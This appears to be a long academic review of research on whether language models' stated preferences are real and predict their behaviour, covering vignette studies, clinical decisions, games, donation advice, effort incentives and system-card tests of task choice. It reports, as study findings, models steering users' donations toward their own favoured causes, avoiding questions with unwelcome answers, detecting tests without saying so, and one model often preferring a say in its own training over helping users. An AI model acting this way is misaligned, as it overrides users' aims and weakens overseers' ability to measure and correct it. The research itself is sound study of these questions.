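The ordinary answers might also be a mixture, with the model drawing a different character on each run. If every character had a consistent ranking, the answers would have to fit a mixture of rankings. Wasson and colleagues tested this on 60 sets of answers. In 36 of them, a single ranking matched the more frequent choice in every pair, but only 13 sets fitted a mixture of rankings.

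A mixture fits less often than a single ranking, even though it allows many rankings, because it also limits how often each choice can occur. Suppose a model picks x over y in 90 per cent of runs, y over z in 90 per cent, and x over z in 60 per cent. The ranking x, y, z matches the more frequent choice in each pair. But the model picks z over x in the other 40 per cent of runs, and 90, 90 and 40 add up to 220, more than the 200 that any mixture of rankings allows. Position bias might explain many of these failures, and the models answered without reasoning. Still, the results give little support to the idea that inconsistent answers come from several consistent characters taking turns.

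### What a fixed scoring rule can reproduce

A program that always picks the option with more letters would be as consistent as the man who always took the top file from an alphabetical pile. Apart from ties, a utility function that counts an option's letters predicts all of the program's choices, but the program doesn't represent anything the options describe, such as poverty or kayaks.

Translating the options would change the program's ranking, so the checks in other languages rule out such a crude rule for GPT-4o. GPT-4o could still be using a rule that scores each outcome by how favourably people write about it, because that score would be much the same in French, with typing errors, or after a long piece of software engineering.

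In general, let $q(x)$ be any fixed score for the description of outcome $x$, and suppose that the log of the odds that a model picks $a$ over $b$ is $q(a)-q(b)$. Around any three outcomes, the differences add up to zero:

$$[q(a)-q(b)] + [q(b)-q(c)] + [q(c)-q(a)] = 0$$

The three differences cannot all be positive, so the more frequent choices never form a cycle, and a researcher who fits utilities to the answers will recover $q$. If the model expects its answer to change nothing, $q(a)-q(b)$ is the difference between what the two answers are worth as answers, written $s(A)-s(B)$ in the formula for an idle answer. This difference need not depend on the values of the outcomes, $V(a)$ and $V(b)$.

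Harder tests have the same limitation. A rule that scores a gamble by averaging the scores of its possible results satisfies expected utility. A program that always spends half its money on each of two goods satisfies GARP at any prices, because a consumer who maximised the product of the two quantities would do the same. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) generates artificial consumers by drawing purchases at random and redrawing any that would violate GARP. Each finished purchase history fits some utility function, even though the computer only drew random numbers and checked them.

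Developers can also train a model to follow a rule of this kind. Buchanan and Foster picked a formula for weighing return against risk and trained a small Llama model to follow it. The model's choices then matched the formula closely. They describe this as installing a preference, which is fair if a preference is a pattern of choice, but the result doesn't show that the model cares what happens to the investor's money.

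Consistency is still worth testing, because if a model's answers kept reversing, no utility function could represent them and a researcher would have no ranking to interpret. Consistency across languages and labels is also good evidence that the answers depend on what the options mean, but it does not show that the model is choosing between the outcomes. A model that prefers less poverty and a model that scores descriptions of outcomes by how people write about those outcomes could both answer consistently, so consistency is no reason to favour one explanation over the other.

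People's choices can be inconsistent and still be choices. Aguiar and Kashaev examined an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 budget choices, and only 20 of them chose consistently enough to satisfy GARP. Whether someone chose a kayak over a canoe depends on the circumstances of that one purchase, and we can't learn the circumstances in which a model answered a question about a kayak by comparing that answer with thousands of its others.

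## Whether a model's answers predict what it does

If a customer says she prefers kayaks to canoes, an economist can check whether she rents kayaks. Researchers have made similar checks on language models by comparing their answers to preference questions with a second measure. In some experiments this is only a longer question, and in others it is a diagnosis, a move in a game, advice to a user or the quality of an essay. A match is better evidence that the answers predict what the model does when the second measure is less like the preference question, because a model can give similar answers to two similar questions whatever it would do elsewhere.

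### Stories that researchers call revealed preference

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked several models 23 general questions and compared the answers with the models' choices in vignettes (short descriptions of a situation). One general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. In a matching vignette, the model is Peter, an attractive man who earns $80,000 a year and has to choose between Veronica, who looks average and earns $90,000, and Flora, who is very attractive and earns $70,000. Gu and colleagues call the answer to the general question a stated preference and the answer to the vignette a revealed preference.

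Researchers asked each general question in ten wordings and compared how often the model favoured a principle in its answers with how often it did so in the vignettes. If a model favoured looks in nine of the ten wordings and picked the better-looking partner in half the vignettes, the difference between the two rates, or deviation, would be 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and about 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

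Some of this needn't be inconsistency. The general question is about what most people do, while the vignette is about what Peter would do, so someone could believe that most people care more about money and still pick Flora. In another set, the general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but in one of the vignettes a car has to hit two people to spare five. A person could consistently accept sacrificing one person but not two.

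In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built AIRiskDilemmas, a much larger set of vignettes. They started from 1,040 short yes-or-no questions about risks from AI, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn each into ten detailed stories, and tested models on 3,000 of the stories. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has been manipulating its test results, but shutting that AI down would halt trials that are helping terminal patients. The model has to say whether it would obscure the truth in its report.

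Claude also labelled each action with the values that support it, from a list of 16 that includes truthfulness, privacy and care. When a model picked an action, that counted as a win for the values supporting it over the values supporting the other action. Chiu and colleagues used these wins to rank the values with the Elo formula, which is also used to rate chess players.

They then asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between the same values by name. The rankings from the names and from the stories correlated at −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. Both models put privacy fourteenth when they compared names and first when they judged stories. The rankings from the stories also agreed more across settings, such as healthcare and education, than the rankings from the names did across different wordings.

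Both rankings come from stated preferences, one about abstract words and the other about detailed hypothetical cases. Chiu and colleagues describe the choices in the stories as what models "actually chose", but the model could only choose between two replies, as it did when asked about value names. A model that says it would report the fraud has not reported anything, and there were no patients to put at risk. Wang and colleagues' objection to the imaginary trolley, that the model faced no actual choice, applies here too.

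The stories may still be the better guide to conduct. When FeldmanHall and colleagues gave people more detail about an imagined situation, those people's answers came closer to what others had really done. To test whether this holds for models, researchers have to compare models' answers to the stories with their behaviour. Chiu and colleagues found that the values models favoured in the stories also predicted their risky behaviour on HarmBench, a separate test of harmful behaviour. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that this comparison is across models, so the result could arise because some models are more cautious than others in every setting. It does not show that a single model's ranking of values guides its own conduct.

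### When a model may decline to choose

*Mind the Gap* repeats both of Chiu and colleagues' measures with 24 models and adds two neutral replies, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". When the models compared values by name, between 48 and 100 per cent of their replies were neutral, depending on the model. In the stories, some small Mistral models gave neutral replies nearly every time, while the Llama models mostly still made a choice.

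The researchers left out the neutral replies and ranked the values in each setting by the remaining choices. How well the two rankings matched depended on where models could be neutral. When models had to choose in both settings, the correlation between the rankings varied widely from model to model. When they could be neutral about the value names but had to choose in the stories, the correlation rose, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they could be neutral in both settings, it fell to around zero or below for many models.

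The improvement makes sense if a model has firm answers about some pairs of values and none about others. Forced choice makes it answer about the others too, perhaps by favouring one option letter, and those answers add noise to the ranking. The later fall in correlation may only reflect how few choices are left. If a model replies "Depends" to 2,900 of the 3,000 stories, its ranking of 16 values rests on the other 100. The same model can therefore seem to follow its stated values or to ignore them, depending on which replies the researcher accepts.

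An answer of "Depends" is also hard to interpret when the story has already supplied the details. The model might need more details, it might rate the actions equally good, or its training might have made it avoid taking sides. An AI system that actually found manipulated test results could ask its supervisors what to do, but if it did nothing, the trials would continue. A forced-choice question is closer to that situation than a question with neutral options, though the answer still has no consequences.

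The researchers also put each model's own ranking of the value names into its instructions before it read the stories. If the ranking described what guides the model, we would expect this reminder to bring its choices closer to the ranking, or at least not move them further away. The match improved for a few small models but got worse for many others, including all the Claude models.

### The costs that a diagnosis implies

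A doctor who sends a patient for treatment on weak evidence must think that missing the disease is much worse than a false alarm. Yamin, Tang and colleagues apply this reasoning to language models in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026). They gave models clinical information about a patient and asked them to diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, they asked the models for the probability that the patient had the disease.

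Let $p$ be that probability, and let $c_{FP}$, $c_{FN}$ and $c_D$ be the costs of a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral. The expected costs of the three decisions are

$$(1-p)\,c_{FP}, \qquad p\,c_{FN}, \qquad c_D$$

for diagnosing the disease, ruling it out and deferring. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed disease 5 and a deferral 0.5, and that the model puts the probability at 0.3. Diagnosing the disease then has an expected cost of 0.7 and ruling it out 1.5, so the model should defer. If it diagnoses the disease instead, it is acting as if a deferral costs more than 0.7. A single decision says little, but Yamin and colleagues used many of them to estimate the ratios between the costs, allowing for some randomness in the choices.

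This method meets Hausman's requirement that anyone who infers a preference from a choice also know what the chooser believes. But the belief is measured by asking the model a question, so the measurement might be inaccurate. Yamin and colleagues tested how much this would matter by adding random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10 per cent on average. The typical cost ratios changed by no more than 2.5 per cent.

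They also asked the models directly what costs they would use, in general and for particular patients. The table gives the share of decisions each set of costs predicts correctly.

| Model | Costs it reports in general | Costs it reports for the patient | Costs estimated from its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
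| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

Random guessing among the three possible decisions would be right a third of the time, so the costs that GPT-5 reported at its minimal setting predicted its decisions less accurately than chance. All the models tended to rate a missed disease as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied.

The comparison favours the estimated costs, because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions that the costs are then used to predict. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time, and any set of costs that assigns a low enough cost to deferral will predict that. For Llama, the estimated costs have an advantage of only about one percentage point over the costs it reported for particular patients. But the gap for the other models is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

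The estimated costs also change with the prompt. When Yamin and colleagues added a model's own probability to the prompt, the model deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. When they told models which costs to use, the decisions usually shifted towards those costs. But GPT-5's decisions shifted the wrong way in 12.5 per cent of settings with high reasoning and 25 per cent with minimal reasoning.

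No patient received any of these diagnoses, so the decisions were not binding. But they are less like survey answers than the vignette responses are, because a model used in a clinic would also diagnose from clinical information, and the prompt did not ask about preferences. A mismatch between the model's answers and its diagnoses is a practical problem, since a hospital that asked the model how it weighs its mistakes would get a misleading answer.

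### Choice lists and games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compares models' answers with their moves in games. The researchers gave three open models 15 sets of choices that measure concern for other people, equality and the environment. Ten sets were established tests from economics and psychology, and the researchers designed the other five. The same models then played three games with a scripted partner, and the prompt explained the rule the partner followed.

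In one of them, the public goods game, each player receives 10 tokens a round and decides how many to contribute. Each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players together, for example 0.4 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. A player who values the partner's tokens as much as her own then gains 1.2 from giving up 1, so she should contribute everything, while a player who cares only about her own tokens should contribute nothing.

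On the choice lists, all three models weighted their partner's tokens about as heavily as their own, but in every game they gave their partner's tokens a weight close to zero. They also gave the environment less weight in the games than on the lists.

One possible explanation is that the models were bad at planning over several rounds, so Abels and colleagues looked at the final round, where there is nothing left to plan for. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than their answers on the choice lists predicted.

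Moves in one game predicted moves in another better. Abels and colleagues gave the models personas with different priorities, such as caring only about the environment. They estimated from each game what the model valued and how reliably it acted on those values, then used the estimates to predict its moves in the other games. In most cases, these predictions were at least as accurate as ones that assumed the model pursued its instructed priorities perfectly.

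This suggests that something stable affects how the models play the games, and that the choice lists don't measure it. It could be a preference for their own payoff or a habit of playing games to win. Rounds, tokens and payoff rules are common in texts about maximising a score, whereas a question about dividing money with someone may prompt answers like those in texts about fairness. Abels and colleagues described each game in only one way, so they didn't test how much the wording matters. The models also couldn't spend the tokens in either setting. The experiment therefore shows that preferences measured with one kind of prompt may not carry over to another. It doesn't show which set of preferences, if either, the model would act on if something real were at stake.

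The lists did better when the prompt told the model what to value. Across all personas, the instructed priorities correlated with the estimated ones at 0.83 for the lists and 0.87 to 0.92 for the games. There were still large exceptions. Models told to care only about the environment gave it nearly all the weight on the lists, but less than half in a game about sharing a natural resource.

### Advice about where to donate

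Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a model's preferences predict how it treats users. They asked five frontier models which entity they preferred in each of the 2,556 possible pairs of 72 potential donation recipients. They also asked each model to rank 36 of the entities in one reply. For every model, this ranking had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the ranking from its pairwise choices.

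In separate conversations, a simulated user asked the model which of two entities to donate to. The correlations between the ranking implied by its advice and the preference ranking were between 0.94 and 0.98. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among the 36 entities, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91.

These are by far the strongest results in this literature, but they are to be expected because the two questions are so similar. The preference question names two entities and asks which one the model prefers, and the advice question names the same two and asks which one the user should support, so the advice could mostly repeat the stated preference. A model that scores entities by how favourably people write about them would give matching answers to both questions, whether or not it cares who gets the money. To discourage refusals, Slama and colleagues also acknowledged in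 the advice prompt that the decision was subjective, and they accept that this may have given the models permission to use their own preferences.

A harder test would use a user whose priorities conflict with the model's preferences. In a revised summary on the Institute's website, Slama and colleagues describe simulated users whose priorities only sometimes matched the model's preferences. They report that all five models gave advice in line with their own preferences. If a model keeps recommending its favourite to a user who has described different aims, the advice is more than a repeated answer, though how much more depends on how often the model overrides those aims.

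Refusals bear less directly on the original question, because researchers count how often the model declines, not which entity it names. When Slama and colleagues stopped using a prompt that discouraged refusals, all five models refused more often if a pair included entities they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Three of the models also gave different reasons, calling donating a personal decision in at least 96 per cent of refusals for the entities they liked best, compared with 51 to 61 per cent for those they liked least. A user would therefore be refused more often over some causes than others without learning why. However, controversy could produce the same pattern, because a model may both rank a controversial entity low and hesitate to discuss it.

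### Whether the earlier answer is still in view

Slama and colleagues used separate conversations, so the models could not copy their earlier answers. This makes a large difference. Gu and colleagues also started a new session for each prompt, because a model that can see its earlier answers tends to stay consistent with them.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, measured how much it matters whether a questionnaire and a task share a conversation. They asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as whether they meant to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game, and then had them do the task. Within one conversation, the correlation between reports and behaviour averaged 0.40 across three tasks, about as high as in people. It was 0.67 for honesty about confidence, 0.47 for giving in to other people's opinions and 0.22 for the card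 game. Questionnaires about broad personality traits barely predicted behaviour.

In a fourth task, which measured implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59. Models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes tended to show more stereotyping, so reports can predict behaviour even when they are wrong about its direction.

The link between a model's questionnaire answers and its behaviour mostly disappeared when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. It remained for implicit bias and honesty but collapsed for giving in to others. Kocielnik and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two reasons why reports and behaviour can match. Something stable in the model may shape both, or the report may influence the behaviour because it is still in the prompt. Only the first kind of match would help a developer predict how the model will behave in conversations without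 the questionnaire.

### Working for a preferred outcome

To test whether models, like people, reveal their preferences partly through effort, Slama and colleagues gave five models passages to read and yes-or-no questions about them. A simulated user explained that correct answers would win money in a competition and that the user would donate the winnings to a named entity. Two of the models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to an entity they preferred. In the clearer case, accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred entity to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. A third model showed a weak effect in the opposite direction, and the other two showed none.

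The models then did longer tasks with software tools, including web searches and computer security puzzles. Slama and colleagues found no effect of preference, but they tested only ten entities per model and warn that they could have missed a small effect. They suggest that when a task consists of helping a user, training models to be helpful may outweigh any preference about who benefits.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* describes a more direct test with seven models and four kinds of writing: essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The researchers first fitted utilities to each model's forced choices, following Mazeika and colleagues. They then told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from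 the bottom third in the other. For DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, saving 60 humans ranked near the top and saving one jellyfish near the bottom.

Three other models judged each pair of texts without seeing the outcomes. If the models worked harder for outcomes they preferred, the text written for the preferred outcome should win clearly more than half the time. The researchers tested three other prompt changes in the same way. The table shows how often the first text in each comparison won, excluding ties.

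| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Plea to try hard against no plea | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

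Preferred outcomes gave results indistinguishable from chance, with no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Telling the model to try hard gave a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28. The researchers also tested harmful outcomes, chosen because training had probably taught models to avoid them. These made the writing worse, even after the researchers removed outright refusals.

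A larger difference in utility did not reliably make the preferred side win more often either. The preferred side won 57 per cent of comparisons in the tenth of the data with the largest differences, but its win rate did not rise steadily before that point. The researchers think this exception arose because the models wrote worse for policies they disliked, since their work for preferred policies was no better than their work for a prompt with no outcome.

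### Whether the models could have tried harder, or believed the offer

A null result would be uninformative if the texts were already as good as the models could make them. They weren't, because adding a plea to try hard improved the texts under an otherwise identical prompt about funding a children's hospital. Texts written for preferred outcomes won 48.6 per cent of comparisons with the texts written without the plea, so the models had room to improve them and did not. The plea may have worked partly through style, since it made the texts longer and increased their use of rare words, and the judges tended to favour both. But a model that wanted to win the competition already had a reason to write whatever judges like.

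A simple calculation shows what else could produce a null. Suppose that writing a better essay raises the model's chance of winning by $\delta$ and costs it $k$, in whatever sense effort costs a model anything. Let $V(x)$ be the value to the model of funding outcome $x$, and $V(0)$ the value of funding nothing. The extra effort is worthwhile if

$$\delta\,[V(x)-V(0)] > k.$$

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.1, and the preferred outcome is worth 4 more than nothing, while the less preferred one is worth 1 more. The expected gains from working harder are then 0.4 and 0.1. If the extra effort lowers utility by 0.2, the model should work harder only for the preferred outcome. If it lowers utility by 0.05, the model should work harder for both, and the two essays should be equally good.

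This second case is plausible, since saving a jellyfish is still better than saving nothing and a model has no obvious reason to save effort. The fitted utilities can't rule it out, because they measure differences between outcomes and don't show which ones the model values more than nothing. But a plea to try harder should have had little effect on a model that was already working hard for both, so the plea's large effect counts against this explanation.

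The expected gain is also zero if $\delta$ is zero, as it would be for a model that thinks there is no sponsor. Some readers of the experiment raised this objection. The researchers reply that harmful outcomes appeared in the same prompts and did change the writing. They add that the preferred outcomes still made no difference when models reasoned before writing an essay, and that in this reasoning the models treated the offer as real much more often than they expressed suspicion.

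The reply shows that the models did not ignore the sentence about the sponsor, but not that they believed it. Training discourages helping to fund a weapon, so such a request may lower the quality of a model's response even if the model thinks the weapon is imaginary. The absence of stated suspicion is also weak evidence of belief, since models can often detect a test without mentioning it. The objection remains open, and would be easier to settle if a sponsor actually funded the outcomes and the models could check this.

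Offers of money have given similar results. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) promised 23 models payment for correct answers in eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, and found no detectable effect. This result is weaker evidence. Every model already added numbers perfectly, so payment could not improve those scores, and the models solved only a quarter of the Sudoku puzzles, perhaps because they lacked the ability. The researchers also did not first establish that the models preferred having money.

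*Motivation in Large Language Models* provides the best evidence that a model's answers do predict what it does. When models reported more motivation for a task, they also did it better, as judged by another model, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.41. But the tasks varied, from explaining computer code to counting to a billion. A model may report less motivation for counting to a billion because people complain about such tasks, and do it badly because it is nearly impossible. The writing competition is the better test of whether the outcome matters, because the task stayed the same and only the outcome changed.

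The same paper does report that, on a fixed task, telling models the task was meaningless reliably made their work worse, while encouraging sentences, including a promise of $1,000, helped some models and not others. A statement that there is no point in trying is close to an instruction not to try, so it resembles the plea for effort more than it resembles an incentive.

### What the missing effort shows about preference

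For someone who thinks preference is only choice, the earlier answers stand despite the writing competition, because the model consistently chose one reply over another and writing an essay is a separate choice. But the result undermines the inference from preferring a reply to preferring the outcome it names. If the model could have made an outcome more likely by writing better and wrote no better, its behaviour gives no sign that it prefers that outcome to the alternative.

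On the dispositional view, the result limits the circumstances in which the disposition operates. The seven models are disposed to name some outcomes over others when a prompt asks them to, but apparently not to write better essays to bring those outcomes about. They might still act on the ranking elsewhere, for example when choosing which of two tasks to carry out. Guala's hermit crabs endure shocks for a good shell, but the essays give no comparable evidence that the models will do more to get an outcome they rank higher.

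The result counts most against the claim that the fitted utilities are states that motivate action, which is how Dietrich and List describe preferences. Hausman's account offers a possible defense, because it holds that preferences lead to action only in combination with beliefs. A model could rank saving 60 humans far above saving a jellyfish and write the same essay for both because it doesn't believe that anyone will be saved. Someone who uses this defense can't treat the essays as evidence for or against the ranking, and still needs other evidence that it exists.

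*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* concludes that seemingly misaligned preferences of this kind are not necessarily a safety concern, although its experiments leave out the most capable models because of their cost. The donation experiments give a reason for caution about that conclusion, because a model's ranking of charities can redirect money even if the model never works harder for the one it prefers. This can happen if it recommends that charity over another to thousands of users, or refuses more often when they ask about the one it ranks lower.

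## Choices that a model has to carry out or pay for

A language model can't receive goods such as a kayak, but it can do tasks. If a prompt offers two tasks and the model has to do the one it names, its answer decides what happens next, as the answer "brown" did for the man choosing between two eggs in Savage's example. Wang and colleagues used this idea in three experiments on 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B to OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

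### Picking a task and then doing it

In each trial, the model read two options, wrote "A" or "B" on the first line of its reply, and immediately began the task it had picked. The researchers randomised which option came first. They converted the choices into Elo ratings and separately estimated how strongly each model favoured the first or second position. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one.

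The first experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of each of six tasks. Three were tedious: converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The other three were creative: writing crossword clues, inventing metaphors and making up joke expansions of acronyms. The longer version had twice as many items, for example 160 temperatures instead of 80.

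A model with a preference only for writing less would pick the shorter list for every task. Wang and colleagues therefore compared how often each model picked the shorter list for tedious and creative tasks that needed about the same amount of text. Models usually picked it more often when the work was tedious, and this difference grew with capability. The correlation between the difference and a general index of ability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. It was 0.58 among nine that don't reason first, which could be chance with so few models.

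Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, and they find it surprising because developers often reward models for doing tedious work. Accuracy might explain some of this aversion. Sorting a list of 160 words offers many chances to make a mistake, whereas a crossword clue has no single correct answer. A model rewarded in training for correct answers could therefore favour short lists without anything like boredom.

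In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers took 180 questions from Quora and added 20 "leisure" questions. To make these, they let models write on any topic, then had another model invent questions that might have prompted the texts. An essay about fungi, for example, led to a casual question about why scientists were only now discovering so much about fungi.

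Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every other kind. Requests to explain a concept or fix a problem came next, and requests for recommendations or ethical judgements ranked low for all 20 models. The highest and lowest categories were typically more than 600 points apart, so a model would choose a question from the highest over one from the lowest about 97 per cent of the time.

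The leisure questions lead to text that models already tend to produce, so they may simply be the easiest to answer. If preference is a disposition, this tendency may be all that liking a subject requires. A mentalist would want evidence that the model values the subject and isn't merely producing likely text.

Wang and colleagues also had the models label a larger set of questions by features such as obscenity, potential for harm and whether an honest answer would be unwelcome. A high chance of an unwelcome answer lowered a question's rating by 310 points on average, which means a model would pick it over an otherwise similar question only about 14 per cent of the time. The effect appeared in all 20 models. The researchers call it covert sycophancy and suggest that training to please users may have taught models to avoid awkward questions instead of flattering the people who ask them.

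The labels are somewhat subjective, since the 20 models agreed on them only moderately. Another question was also always available. The result is good evidence that models would rather answer something else, but it doesn't show whether they stay silent or answer less truthfully when the awkward question is the only one.

The third experiment used job tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI collection that covers 44 occupations. Professional, scientific and technical work rated highest, and real estate lowest. Models agreed less about jobs than about questions, with a median correlation between two models' rankings of 0.53 for industry sectors and 0.79 for categories of question.

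More capable models also made fewer circular choices. For the questions, the correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67, and it was still −0.60 when the researchers excluded models with a strong bias towards one position. For the job tasks, excluding those models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero. Mazeika and colleagues found the same pattern in choices that models didn't have to carry out. It therefore seems to extend to choices of which question to answer, but the evidence for jobs is weak.

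### Whether doing the task matters to the model

Wang and colleagues describe their design as incentive-compatible because the model does the task it names. The design has an unusual advantage over experiments with people, who have to trust the experimenter to deliver what they chose. The model does the task itself on the next line of the same reply, so it can expect to do it even if it recognises the prompt as a test.

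The formula for the value of an answer shows what this achieves. When a question is idle, a model that understands its situation expects its answer to have no effect on the outcomes. Here it can expect an effect close to 1, so the difference between answering "A" and answering "B" is roughly

$$V(a)-V(b)+s(A)-s(B).$$

$V(a)$ and $V(b)$ are now the values to the model of doing the two tasks, and $s$ still covers everything else that favours one reply. Making the answer binding adds the values of the tasks to the calculation, but it can't make them nonzero. If both are zero, $s$ alone determines the reply, as in the kayak example. The design is then incentive-compatible only in the trivial sense that no answer is worse for the model than any other.

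We would know that 160 temperature conversions take up a person's evening even if she had never chosen between two lists. Nobody has comparable evidence about a model. A longer list makes the software compute more tokens, but the model doesn't give up anything else it would have done with the time. Wang and colleagues measure effort by the number of tokens and accept that this may not capture a model's exertion, if models exert themselves at all.

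The position biases suggest that some models had little at stake. On the job tasks, Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 points towards whichever task came first, or odds of 257 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 639 points towards the second, or about 40 to 1. The researchers remove these biases from their ratings, but a person who had to do the job she named would be very unlikely to pick it for its position on the page. The objection doesn't apply to every model, since the biases of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same tasks were only 34 and 16 points.

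The job tasks are also less binding than the others. To save money, Wang and colleagues stopped each reply after 300 tokens, so models only began the work. They point out that the models had no information about this limit when they chose. That is a fair defence, because a choice depends on what the chooser expects. But the prompt was a request for a preference "before we assign" the task, and it mentioned reference files that the model would receive later. A model could reasonably treat that as a survey about work it might never finish.

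A direct test would offer a model the same pairs of tasks twice, once requiring it to do the task it chose and once not. If its ranking changed, we would know that having to do the work affected its choices.

### Anthropic's tests of task preference

Anthropic has come close to running that comparison. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on its tests of the model, Anthropic describes giving the model pairs of tasks and instructing it to complete whichever it preferred. Some tasks were ways of opting out, such as "Do nothing".

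A choice between two tasks shows which one a model ranks higher, but the model might prefer to do neither. Letting it opt out gives a better measure than a plain ranking because it provides a zero point for comparing tasks. Anthropic compared Opus 4's rating of each task with the average for opting out, and 87.2 per cent of the harmful tasks fell below that average, compared with 7.9 per cent of those with a positive impact. However, training also teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so a model that dislikes causing harm and one that has only learned to refuse would produce the same result. Opus 4 also leaned towards easier tasks and ones that left it free to do as it liked, and these preferences are harder to explain by refusal training.

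The card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports a larger test with 3,600 tasks, most of them based on real user requests. Anthropic found that this model favoured difficult tasks more than any other model it tested. In one example, it chose developing an art experience about an animal's sensory world over developing a cheap water filter. It explained that the filter was more useful but the art was captivating.

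That explanation may be wrong, but another result supports it. When Anthropic asked the model to complete the more helpful task in each pair, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.48 with its usual one. If the model usually picked whatever sounded most helpful, the two rankings should have matched closely.

Anthropic also varied the consequences of the model's answer. In one version, a casual rewording, the model didn't have to complete the task it chose. In another, the prompt said that other AI agents would do the leftover tasks in a shared queue. This changes what the model gives up, because the task it turns down still gets done. A model that picked tasks to help the people who needed them would have less reason to pick the urgent ones. Excluding the version about helpfulness, the correlations between rankings from different versions ranged from 0.73 to 0.89.

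The ranking stayed much the same whether or not the model had to do the work. This may be because its hypothetical answers predict its binding ones, or because having to do the work never affected its answers. The harmful tasks on the list may also have inflated the correlations, since they probably ranked near the bottom in every version.

Eleos AI Research, an outside group that studies AI welfare, tested two earlier snapshots of the same model. According to Eleos's summary in the card, when harmful tasks were excluded, the model's stated preferences only weakly predicted which tasks it chose. Its stated preferences favored creative and complex tasks, but it didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones. This fits poorly with Anthropic's finding that the model picks difficult work. The different snapshots and tasks might explain the conflict, but the conflict is a reason not to rely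 on either result alone.

Eleos also varied how much the user cared whether the work got done. The model wrote cheerful corporate prose without protest when told to. It declined many of these tasks when the prompt explained that the user didn't mind either way, though it still did other mundane ones. An instruction to do a task can hide a model's reluctance to do it, which is a strong argument for giving the model the option to do nothing.

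Such tests have continued, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a section on task preferences. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that it showed no aversion to tasks that the user presented coldly or with contempt. Anthropic had not seen this in earlier models, so a task's appeal to a model can depend on the user's tone as well as the task's content.

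### Questions that only the developer can make good on

In a second kind of test in the cards, the model does not carry out what it picks. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview whether it would rather have a change to its own situation, such as a say in its training, or help a user. In the default version, the model chose the change over saving someone a few hours' work 83 per cent of the time, but over preventing a minor harm, such as an insult to one person, only 12 per cent of the time.

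Nothing in the experiment depended on these answers. Unlike the kayak question, though, these questions came from an organisation that could make many of the changes. In Carson and Groves's terms, they might be consequential if the model thinks Anthropic will take notice. The wording seems to matter for this reason or a similar one. When the prompt didn't mention Anthropic's model welfare team, the model chose changes over minor helpfulness only 59 per cent of the time. It may have thought the team was more likely to act on its answer, or it may have given the answer that seemed to suit the team.

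Answers to these questions also vary between models. Sonnet 5's answers showed more willingness than earlier models' to give up helpfulness for such changes, while Mythos 5.1's showed less than most. In Anthropic's interviews with Mythos 5.1 about its situation, the most frequent concern was that the model might answer positively only because of its training. The same doubt applies to its answers about trade-offs. Anthropic could make the questions binding by choosing a few changes it is prepared to make, drawing one pair at random as Savage suggested, and carrying out the model's choice.

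### Leaving a conversation

A model that can leave a conversation can make a choice without being asked what it prefers. Anthropic had another Claude model play 850 simulated users in conversations that Opus 4 could end at any point. Opus 4 most often left early when users asked for harmful or sexual content or violated someone's privacy. It rarely left conversations about coding, the law or explaining a concept.

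The users weren't real, but leaving did end the conversation, so the model gave up the rest of the exchange and any chance to improve it. This is more like an animal leaving a place where it gets shocks than like a survey answer. It is less clear what the model gained, since it had nothing else to do. Leaving is also similar to refusing, and training encourages models to refuse much the same requests.

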